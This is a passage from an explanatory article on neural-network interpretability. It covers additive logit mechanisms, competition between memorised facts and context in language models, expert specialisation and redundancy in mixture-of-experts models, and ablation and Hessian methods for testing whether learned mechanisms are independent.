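- Every possible frequency has the same number of neurons, N.
- All neurons have the same overall strength, s.
- Within each frequency, the phases balance so that the terms in 2φ and 4φ sum to zero.

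The logit of answer c is then

(sN/2) × [−1 + (p/2)·1(c = a + b) + (p/4)·1(c = 2a) + (p/4)·1(c = 2b)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For p = 23, a = 3 and b = 7, the bracket is 10.5 for the right answer, 10. It is 4.75 for the answers 6 and 14, and −1 for all the others. The false peaks at 2a and 2b come from the squared factor in front of each neuron's contribution. They do no harm if the weights are large enough, because softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the highest logit.

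The trained network meets these conditions only approximately. Its phases are close to evenly spread and its neurons have similar strengths, but the number of neurons per frequency depends on the random initialisation, and the neurons are ReLUs. The result therefore describes an idealised version of the network. Replacing ReLU with squaring in the earlier experiment did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that the idealised version is a good approximation.

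The formula also shows how much redundancy such a network would have. Suppose one frequency has 47 neurons with perfectly balanced phases. Removing one neuron leaves a useful signal of up to 46 units and an uncancelled error of at most 3, so single neurons are nearly dispensable. With p = 23, the right answer leads the false peaks by 5.75 and all other answers by at least 11.5. Removing one frequency lowers the first lead by at most 1 and the second by at most 4, so the network could lose any two of its 11 frequencies and still answer every sum correctly. The network with three modules failed on most sums after losing one module.

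He and colleagues also found that, with the number of neurons fixed, the right answer's lead was smaller when they restricted the network to fewer frequencies or spread the phases unevenly. A network with spare neurons can therefore gain both accuracy and redundancy by covering all the frequencies.

### How language models add up evidence for a fact

Language models also add logits. At each position in a text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention head adds its output to this running total, and so does every MLP, which is a layer of ordinary neurons. At the end, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary:

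logits ≈ Σⱼ (s · δⱼ · W) + b

Here δⱼ is the output of component j, s is the rescaling for the current prompt, and b is a constant. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that this sum matches the model's real logits to within 0.0001. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered the logit of each possible next word. This method, called direct logit attribution, does not count indirect effects, such as one head changing the input of a later head.

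Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, used it to study how Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, completes sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four mechanisms:

- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, whatever the subject is.
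- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do some of each.
- *MLPs* raise many countries, without favouring the right one.

The researchers classed a head as a subject head if the subject accounted for more than ten times as much of the head's contribution to the right answer as the relation did, and as a relation head if the reverse was true.

An invented example shows why summing the outputs of complementary heads works. Suppose subject heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 3 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 6, because both sets of heads raise it, and the other two words have 3 each. Softmax over these three words gives "Italy" 91%. With only the subject heads, "Italy" and "Rome" would tie, and with only the relation heads, "Italy" and "Spain" would tie.

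Some of the evidence that the heads work separately comes from their mistakes. A subject head that responds to sports still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Replacing the relation heads' outputs with those from other prompts did not lower performance on average, so these heads do not seem to depend on the subject.

Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif. It requires several components that each directly raise the right answer's score, that differ in which other answers they raise, and whose sum favours the right answer even if no component does so alone. The second requirement excludes exact duplicates, which would only increase the model's confidence. Their example is a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if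 it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 favours "false", so the network answers "true" only for multiples of 6. Without either circuit, it would always answer "false" but still be right for five numbers out of six. Overall accuracy can therefore make a mechanism look unimportant even when every "true" answer depends on it.

Some subject heads are not so clearly insufficient on their own. They raise the right answer much more than other words of the same kind, so on some prompts they might account for most of the model's preference for it. The data set was also small and handwritten, and it included only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely words. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in a brief look at other models, but in larger ones the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject. They suggest, but did not test, that models favour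 addition because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one deep one.

### When memory and context push in opposite directions

The components of a language model can also work against each other. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*Competition of Mechanisms*, 2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact gives "Apple", and copying from the prompt gives "Google". The copied falsehood beat the fact in 96% of cases in GPT-2 small and about 70% in Pythia-6.9B.

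Several attention heads in GPT-2 strongly favoured the copied word, and two of the model's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total push against it. These two heads attended to the false word, "Google", and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 5, the model favoured the fact about half of the time. Disabling the heads reduced how often the model favoured the fact from 4.13% to 0.65%.

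These heads help "Apple" only by weakening its main rival. They provide no evidence for "Apple" themselves, so they are neither redundant with nor complementary to the mechanism that recalls the fact. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put true statements in the prompt to test whether the heads specifically target falsehoods. Strengthening the heads suppressed the correct word as well. The heads reduce copying in general, so they help the correct answer only when the text to be copied is false.

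*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), another replication, confirmed the main results in both models but found problems with the data. Only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts met the stated condition that the model knew the fact. Over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of these contained the answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". On the filtered prompts, strengthening the two heads raised the fact's share from 5% to 46%, but outside the technology and vehicle categories, the copied word still usually won.

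Changing the prompt had as large an effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence was a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the fact 50% of the time without any intervention. Strengthening the heads as well nearly eliminated the copied answer, but GPT-2 then gave some other word for about a third of the prompts. This is further evidence that the heads suppress copying rather than supply the fact.

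The same method had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Disabling the strongest copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the fact's share only from 15% to about 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues could not determine whether more heads contribute in this model or direct logit attribution misses the important ones.

### Weights that change with the prompt

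*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports some success in shifting models between stored knowledge and context by removing selected "memory heads" or "context heads" in later layers, which moved the models towards the other source. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can contribute to both, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise distinguishes components by their dominant function. In models that process images as well as text, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a rough division in which a few attention heads in the upper layers favour what the image shows, while MLPs favour stored knowledge.

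The balance between memory and context also changes from prompt to prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models relied more on memory overall, but rephrasing the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in a single model. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of irrelevant text on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers copied from the prompt from 29% to 93%, while similar text lowered it in some other models.

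The residual stream adds up each component's contribution, but the size of each contribution depends on the prompt, so a language model combines adding logits with learned weighting. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a simple case found by Minder and colleagues. They trained models to choose between context and prior knowledge, and found a single direction in one layer that controlled how strongly the model relied on the context.

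Fouilhé and colleagues also measured at which layer the two answers separate, by applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer. In every model family they tested, one answer scored clearly higher than the other only in the second half of the network. The method detects only information that the final matrix can decode, so the choice may begin earlier in a form it misses.

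More capable models still do worse when a passage contradicts what they have learned. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 had to answer questions from a passage, and it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its learned knowledge than when there was no contradiction.

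## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models learn different things?

Each mixture layer in a mixture-of-experts model replaces one large MLP with many small expert networks and combines their outputs using learned weights. This design does not guarantee that the experts differ, although the name suggests specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry. Like the parts of Béna and Goodman's two-part networks, the experts may learn to do the same thing.

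### How a router selects experts

A small network called the router gives every expert a score for the current token. The k experts with the highest scores run, softmax turns their scores into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Here x is the token's current representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight given to that output. The main difference from the 1991 gating network is that experts outside the top k do not run, which saves computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer but runs only eight, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters. Each layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may go to different experts.

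The table shows an invented layer with four experts, two of which run. Each output here is a single number, whereas real outputs are lists of thousands of numbers. The outputs in brackets are what the idle experts would have produced.

| Expert | Router score | Weight | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 4 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | (4) | 0 |
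| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | (−6) | 0 |

The layer's output is 3.19. If expert 1 is deleted, expert 3 replaces it, the weights become 0.62 for expert 2 and 0.38 for expert 3, and the output falls to 2.13. Expert 3 is an exact duplicate of expert 1 on this token, but the output still changes because the router gives expert 3 a lower weight. Deleting expert 4 changes nothing, but only because this token does not use it, and it might be essential on another token.

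### Collapse and load balancing

Training improves only the experts that run. An expert that starts out slightly better than the rest receives more tokens, learns from them and then receives even more, while the others stay close to their random starting weights. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed* that routers without a countermeasure tend to collapse in this way, sending most tokens to a few experts.

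The usual countermeasure is a load-balancing loss, which training adds to the prediction error:

L = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four equally used experts, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets every token with a probability of 1, the value is 4. The slope of the penalty with respect to Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so training lowers the router's probabilities most for the busiest experts. DeepSeek-V3 instead gives each expert a bias that shifts its score up or down depending on how busy it is.

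Balancing also keeps the hardware busy, because experts often sit on different chips and the layer can't finish until the slowest chip does. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these two purposes can conflict, since the hardware needs an even load but the model may need uneven specialisation.

Balancing the load across experts does not ensure that they learn different things. *Expert Race* (2025) gives a small example in which four experts each process two tokens, so the load is even. But experts 1 and 2 receive the same tokens as each other, as do experts 3 and 4, so each pair works like one wider expert. The balancing loss does not penalize this, because it depends only on how much each expert is used.

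Balancing the load can make experts more alike. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, describe a feedback loop. To even out the load, the router sends some tokens to experts that suit them poorly, and those experts then learn from tokens that others already handle. As the experts' outputs become more similar, it matters less which one the router picks, so its choices become more uniform. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) notes that when the routing probabilities are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can switch a token to another expert, so many experts receive similar tokens. Guo and colleagues added one loss that penalises similar outputs from experts running on the same token and another that rewards decisive routing. These losses reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45% and kept the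 load about as even as before.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can in principle be both distinct and evenly used. In practice, much depends on how much text the balancing covers. Falke and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. The models had 32 experts and ran four per token, so each language could have had four experts to itself with a perfectly even load. Balancing each sequence separately reduced specialisation, because it spread every German sequence, for example, over all 32 experts. With balancing across up to 64 sequences, the experts could be both specialised and evenly used. Which of four balancing methods they used made little difference, and the pattern held in a model 35 times larger.

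The models predicted text best when a fixed rule sent only the half of the tokens most typical of a single language to the experts for that language, and the router placed the rest, such as digits and punctuation. They did worst under complete specialisation, when the rule sent every token to the experts for its language.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that specialisation is much rarer than people assume. They tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computing and engineering, social science, humanities, language, and business and law. For each domain, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them.

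An expert became a candidate if it was among the top k in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). From the candidates in each layer, the researchers kept those that best combined a high average rank with a stable rank. They call the result a standing committee.

| Model | Experts per layer | Run per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
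| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 that always run | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The ranges cover all the mixture layers of each model. On average, two domains shared about 93% of their top experts. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context.

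Wang and colleagues also disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and redistributed its weight among the remaining experts. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for the last. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts clearly matter, but the experiment does not show what they do. With the last layer's committee disabled, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of particular skills. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare disabling the committee with disabling random experts or other equally busy ones.

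Their measure of routing is also a problem because, by default, they read the router's weights only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, which could make the domains look more alike than they are. As a check, they analysed DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups, and again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the weight.

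But the MMLU and web-text committees have mostly different members. In the 14 layers with published lists for both, they share no experts in six and only one in each of the other eight. So the committees are stable across MMLU's subjects, but much less so across different kinds of text.

A standing committee, a group of experts that the model uses for every subject, is not a sign of redundancy. If disabling one of these experts ruins the answers, the other experts do not duplicate it.

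### Experts that always run

DeepSeek's models include shared experts, which process every token without being selected by the router. The layer adds their outputs to the weighted sum. Shared experts are meant to store common knowledge, such as grammar, once, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts in each layer, yet its committees reach the largest share of routing weight among the three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that shared experts do not stop the routed ones from centralising. The evidence is weak, because the three models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the same model with and without shared experts.

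### Subjects, grammar or narrow tasks?

Researchers who look for specialisation find it, but disagree about what the experts specialise in. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by how a standard model routed them, and the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English and reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

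Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts carry out narrow tasks. They collected the passages in which an expert changed the model's internal state most and asked a language model to describe what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine", another closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a third supports the wording of patents and legal documents. An expert in another model, ERNIE, completes phrases after "and" or "or".

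To test the descriptions, they wrote new prompts for 30 of OLMoE's experts. The router consistently selected an expert on prompts that matched its description, and left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts. The descriptions therefore predict fairly well when an expert runs, but the test does not show whether another expert could do the same job.

The disagreement may come from treating the expert as the unit of analysis. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored single neurons inside the experts of six models by how much each adds to its layer's output. The text came from several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% for neurons chosen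 at random.

The neurons for one domain are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other domains. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important to only one domain, and the router preferentially sent text from that domain to them. An expert can therefore have many neurons for mathematics and still receive a mix of tokens. Some of the sharing between domains comes from common token types, so the grammatical account is also partly right.

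### Removing and merging experts

If many experts were duplicates, deleting some should do little harm. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026, Tencent) deleted a quarter or half of the experts in four recent models without retraining. It chose the experts whose removal would change their layer's output least, accounting for the experts the router would select instead. The table gives average scores on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and tool use, and separate scores for SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge.

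| Model | Average score with 0%, 25% and 50% removed | Knowledge score with 0%, 25% and 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.8, 44.5, 40.1 | 38.5, 34.2, 33.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.6, 62.1, 58.7 | 62.8, 57.8, 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 59.2, 61.0, 55.6 | 60.3, 56.0, 46.4 |
| Hy3 | 63.7, 63.4, 59.5 | 64.7, 59.2, 46.3 |

Removing a quarter of the experts barely changes the average scores but lowers the knowledge scores by 4 to 6 points. Removing half lowers the averages by 3 to 5 points and the knowledge scores by as much as 18. Hy3's average hid much of the damage because its score on a mathematics competition rose from 82.9 to 92.3 after it lost half of its experts.

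The method of choosing which experts to delete also matters. When Song and Zheng deleted the half that the router selected least often, GLM-4.7-Flash averaged only 27.9 and solved none of the competition problems, so some rarely used experts are evidently necessary.

Merging offers another way to check whether experts differ, since merging two identical experts adds nothing. In experiments on OLMoE, *DPMA* (2026) compares only deleting experts with a method that can also merge them into the remaining ones. Averaged over eight tests and five levels of compression, accuracy was 45.7% with deletion alone and 47.4% to 48.0% with the combined method. The deleted experts must therefore have contained something useful that the others lacked, though the gain is small.

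### Duplicate experts or unused ones?

Song and Zheng explain why a small loss is ambiguous. Suppose an expert has weight w on a token, its output is f, and the layer's combined output is c. If no replacement steps in, deleting the expert changes the layer's output by

w/(1 − w) · |f − c|

Deleting an expert changes the combined output little if the remaining experts produce nearly the same result without it, or if the expert had almost no weight for that token. The size of the expert's output does not by itself determine the change. For example, three equally weighted experts with outputs of 8, 3 and 10 have an average of 7. Deleting the 8 changes the average by only 0.5, while deleting the 3 changes it by 2.

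If a model does well on a test without some of its experts, testing it on other kinds of text helps to show whether those experts are duplicates or were just not needed for the first test. Duplicates should be dispensable on every kind of text. Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *KEEP*, ranked the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by how much they contributed to different kinds of text. The half that contributed most to mathematics accounted for 93% of the experts' contribution there but only 53% in creative writing, where a random half would account for about 50%. An experimenter who tested only mathematics could therefore delete the other half and conclude that it was redundant, although it accounts for nearly half of the experts' contribution in creative writing.

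Kleinegger and Alistarh then selected experts separately for each prompt in three models. Their method runs the full model on the prompt, predicts which experts will be needed for the answer, and disables the rest while the model writes it.

| Method | Result with 50% of experts removed | Result with 75% removed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all prompts | Loses about 6–8 points | Loses about 26–40 points |
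| A new set for each prompt | Keeps at least 99% of accuracy | Keeps 90–97% of accuracy |

Part of the advantage comes from reading the prompt with the full model. When Kleinegger and Alistarh also used the full model to read the prompt for the fixed set, the fixed set recovered up to 10 points at 75% removal but remained far less accurate than the full model. Most of the gain at that level therefore comes from matching the experts to the prompt.

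Accuracy scores also understate the damage from removing experts. Models that kept a fixed half of their experts wrote 38% to 164% more text on the same tests, which Kleinegger and Alistarh attribute to overlong reasoning and repetitive loops.

On this evidence, most of the experts that can be deleted with little effect on test scores are ones the test doesn't use, and exact duplicates are probably uncommon. Partial duplication is harder to rule out. The most direct check would be to delete an expert and measure the loss only on the tokens the router used to send to it, then delete its likely replacement too and measure again.

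### Training groups of experts to work alone

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the experts most relevant to a subject do not work well without the rest. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained one with 128 experts per layer, then kept only the quarter most relevant to each subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they kept only an eighth, it fell by about 15 points.

They trained a second model, EMO, with the same architecture and data, but required all the tokens in a document to use experts from a shared pool. To choose the pool, the program averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. A document usually stays on one subject, so experts that work on the same subject end up in the same pools, even though nobody labels the documents by subject. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns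 to work with groups of any size.

Balancing the load within a few documents at a time made training unstable, because this spread each document over many experts while the pool confined each document to a few. The researchers therefore balanced the load across many documents, which is consistent with what Falke and colleagues found.

EMO lost only about 1 point with a quarter of its experts, and about 3 with an eighth. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the groups now matched topics such as health, politics and film reviews. The restriction slightly hurt the full EMO model, which scored lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests, though never by more than 2 points.

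Small groups of randomly chosen experts performed no better than guessing, so the groups are not interchangeable. One worked example was enough to identify a suitable group for a subject. Training a group of 32 experts separately and putting it back into the full model improved the model, but it still performed worse than the group alone.

These results show that a group of experts can be enough to handle its subject, but not that the model needs that group to do so. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children, but they have not tested whether the remaining experts would still produce such content.

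## How can one test whether two learned mechanisms are independent?

Even if a group of experts can handle its subject alone, it may not be independent of the rest of the model, because removing it could change how the rest works. One can test whether two mechanisms are independent by removing each separately, then both together, and comparing the damage. One can also look for weight changes that harm one mechanism without harming the other.

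### Removing one part, then both

Let D(A) be the damage from removing mechanism A, D(B) the damage from removing B, and D(A and B) the damage from removing both. The interaction between them is

interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

If it is zero, the damage is additive, so removing B does the same damage whether or not A is present. We would expect this of independent mechanisms whose outputs the network adds up.

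A positive interaction means that each mechanism partly makes up for the loss of the other, so they are redundant or one is a backup. A negative interaction means that the harm from removing one overlaps with the harm from removing the other. This happens when one mechanism supplies the other's input or when the task requires both.

If two mechanisms are fully redundant, the network's performance may not drop until both are removed. If removing both has no effect, the test data may not require either mechanism, or a third mechanism may compensate for their loss.

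*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these cases as logic gates. An OR gate works as long as one of its inputs arrives, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The researchers used two searches to sort the connections in GPT-2 small. One removed signals from a normal run, and the other restored signals to a run on an altered prompt. Removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing, but restoring one is enough to switch the gate on, so only the second search finds all of its connections. The first search finds all the connections of AND gates, and both searches find ADDER connections.

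The researchers then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second connection made little further difference at AND gates but a large difference at ADDER gates, while removing just one had little effect at OR gates. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, as expected if those inputs are redundant.

The method also applies outside language models. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two neurons in a small digit classifier. Removing both made the network misclassify more than half of the digits in one class, which it had classified correctly when either neuron was removed alone.

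Some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines a model trained on single-cell biological data. Removing two related features together typically did 0.74 times as much damage as the sum of removing each alone. This shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that either feature is enough without the other. If either were enough, removing both would have done more damage than the sum.

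### The same damage on different scales

The sign of the interaction can depend on how the experimenter measures damage. Suppose a network chooses between "beagle" and "pug", and its snout and ear mechanisms each add 3 to the correct breed's logit lead without affecting each other.

| | Logit lead | Probability of the right breed | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 100% |
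| One removed (either) | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 100% |
| Both removed | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Sum of the two single damages | 6 | 9.0 points | 0.092 | 0 points |
| Damage from removing both | 6 | 49.8 points | 0.691 | 50 points |

Removing both mechanisms does exactly as much damage to the logits as the two single removals added together. The damage to the loss, however, is about 7.5 times the sum of the single damages, and accuracy falls only when both mechanisms are removed. The mechanisms are therefore both independent, as the additive logit damage shows, and redundant, as the accuracies show.

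If a constant of 4 now favours the wrong breed, the lead is 2 with both mechanisms, −1 with one and −4 with neither. Removing either mechanism lowers accuracy from 100% to zero, and removing both cannot lower it further, so the interaction in accuracy is now negative. The logits are still additive. The loss rises by 1.19 when either mechanism is removed and by 3.89 when both are, which is again more than the sum of the two single rises.

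When there are two possible answers and both mechanisms add to the right answer's lead, removing both always raises the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, because the loss curve gets steeper as the lead shrinks. A greater-than-additive increase in loss is therefore not evidence of redundancy by itself.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a general version of this point for the interaction between one component and the rest of a model. The size of the interaction depends on how far the intervention moves each and how strongly the output measure curves over that range. If the effects add, the interaction is zero. Logits are therefore usually the best scale for components that write to the residual stream, although later layers can still respond nonlinearly to the sum.

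An average over many prompts can also hide interactions. Two mechanisms might be redundant on half of the prompts and depend on each other on the other half, so that their average interaction is near zero. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single signed score mixes together what each part contributes alone, what the parts duplicate and what they achieve only together.

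### A double ablation in GPT-2

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of a joint ablation in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output and eight more that they labelled backups.

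With all the heads working, "Mary" led "John" by 2.57 logits on average. Removing the three main heads lowered the lead by 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore

1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72

Since the damage is measured in logits, the curve of the loss cannot explain this. Some of the remaining parts must have responded to the removal. Gong and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the backups, whose contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 once the main heads were gone. When they removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups as a group are therefore not independent of the main heads.

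Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effects of three of the eight heads in the group differed by at most 0.02 with and without the main heads, while another head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. A test on a whole group can therefore show dependence even if some of its members are nearly independent.

Accuracy would have been a poor guide here, because a large drop can mean that the experimenter broke something else. Removing the main heads and the known backups left the model with 71% accuracy. Removing the main heads and eight heads chosen by a standard attribution method left it with 18%, but none of those eight was a known backup, and removing them changed the model's output in a very different way.

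Testing heads one at a time would not have revealed the backups either. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in measurements of the intact model. They solve this by removing a known mechanism first and then checking which other components have become more important. This takes two ablations per candidate but requires knowing the first mechanism. Without that knowledge, a full search of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would mean testing 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three.

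### What to put in place of a removed part

An ablation can make independent mechanisms appear to interact if the replacement value disturbs the rest of the network. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer according to the stream's overall size. Setting a head's output to zero changes that size, so every other signal becomes stronger or weaker even if no other component has responded. Gong and colleagues repeated their test with the rescaling held fixed. The effects of the backup components still grew by about 80% as much as before, so most of the growth was a real response.

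Replacing a part with its average output causes a different problem. If a neuron is at +1 for one name and −1 for another, its average is zero, which may be a value no prompt produces. Later parts of the network would then never have received that value in training, so their response to it may be poor evidence of how they normally work.

Using the output from an altered prompt avoids impossible values, but the result then depends on the prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once by disrupting the head in a normal run and once by restoring it in a run on an altered prompt. If the heads did not interact, both measurements would rank them in the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three different names. With three different names, restoring one of the main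 name-copying heads raised the lead by 2.58, while disrupting it in the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29.

### How sharply the loss bends

Ablating neurons works best when each mechanism has its own neurons. The 2023 essay on snout and ear detectors looks for separate directions in weight space instead, to get a test that would also work when two mechanisms share neurons. Moving along a direction in weight space changes many weights at once in fixed proportions.

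At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction, so the effect of a small change depends on how sharply the loss bends. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that describes this bending. For a small change δ to the weights,

change in loss ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions whose effects on the loss add without cross terms. Each has an eigenvalue κ, and a step of length t along it raises the loss by ½κt². A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a direction with κ = 100, and by 0.00005 along one with κ = 0.01.

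The top eigenvectors, those with the largest eigenvalues, show which combinations of weights the network depends on most. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) notes that trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. It uses the flat directions, those with eigenvalues near zero, to look for networks with different internal workings and nearly the same outputs.

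### Damaging one mechanism and sparing the other

The test in the 2023 essay needs a separate data set for each mechanism. For the network trained on mixtures of digits and patterns, the researchers used digits alone and patterns alone, and calculated the top eigenvectors of the loss on each. To damage the pattern mechanism and keep the digit mechanism, they changed the weights by

Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v

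Here v is a top eigenvector for patterns, the rows of V are the top eigenvectors for digits, and t sets the size of the step. VᵀVv is the part of v that lies in the span of the digit eigenvectors, and multiplying v by I − VᵀV subtracts that part.

Suppose a network has three weights, digits depend only on the first, and v is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then V is (1, 0, 0), and the update is t(0, 0.8, 0). The first weight does not change, so the digit mechanism is unaffected. The update still moves the weights by 0.64t along v, so it does 0.64², or 41%, of the damage to patterns that the full step would have done. If v were (1, 0, 0), the update would be zero, because the two mechanisms would depend on exactly the same direction.

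The loss rose most on the data set the researchers chose to damage and stayed lowest on the one they chose to keep. The same happened when they swapped the two data sets. The loss on the mixed images fell between the other two losses and was below their average. The researchers concluded that the two mechanisms were independent, at least in their most important directions.

This is reasonable evidence that either rule can be damaged without the other, but part of the result is built into the method. The update avoids the directions that matter most for the kept data set, so a small step can hardly harm performance on that set. The result is still informative because enough of v remained to damage the other mechanism.

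The small overlap between digits and patterns could partly reflect the number of weights. In a network with 100,000 weights, a random direction has on average only 0.05% of its squared length within any given set of 50 perpendicular directions. Two data sets that clearly rely on the same mechanism, such as digits in thick and thin handwriting, would provide a useful comparison. If their top directions overlapped heavily, the small overlap between digits and patterns would be much stronger evidence of independence.

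The network had also received extra training on digits alone and patterns alone so that it would do well on all three data sets. This made the measurements cleaner, but it may have made the mechanisms more separate than ordinary training would. After a quick check, the researchers thought a network trained only on mixtures behaved similarly.

### Searching without separate data sets

In practice, nobody may know which rules a network has learned, so there may be no separate data set for each one. The researchers first tried a middle case, in which they knew about the pattern rule and used it to find the digit rule. This worked reasonably well, though not as well as having data for both rules.

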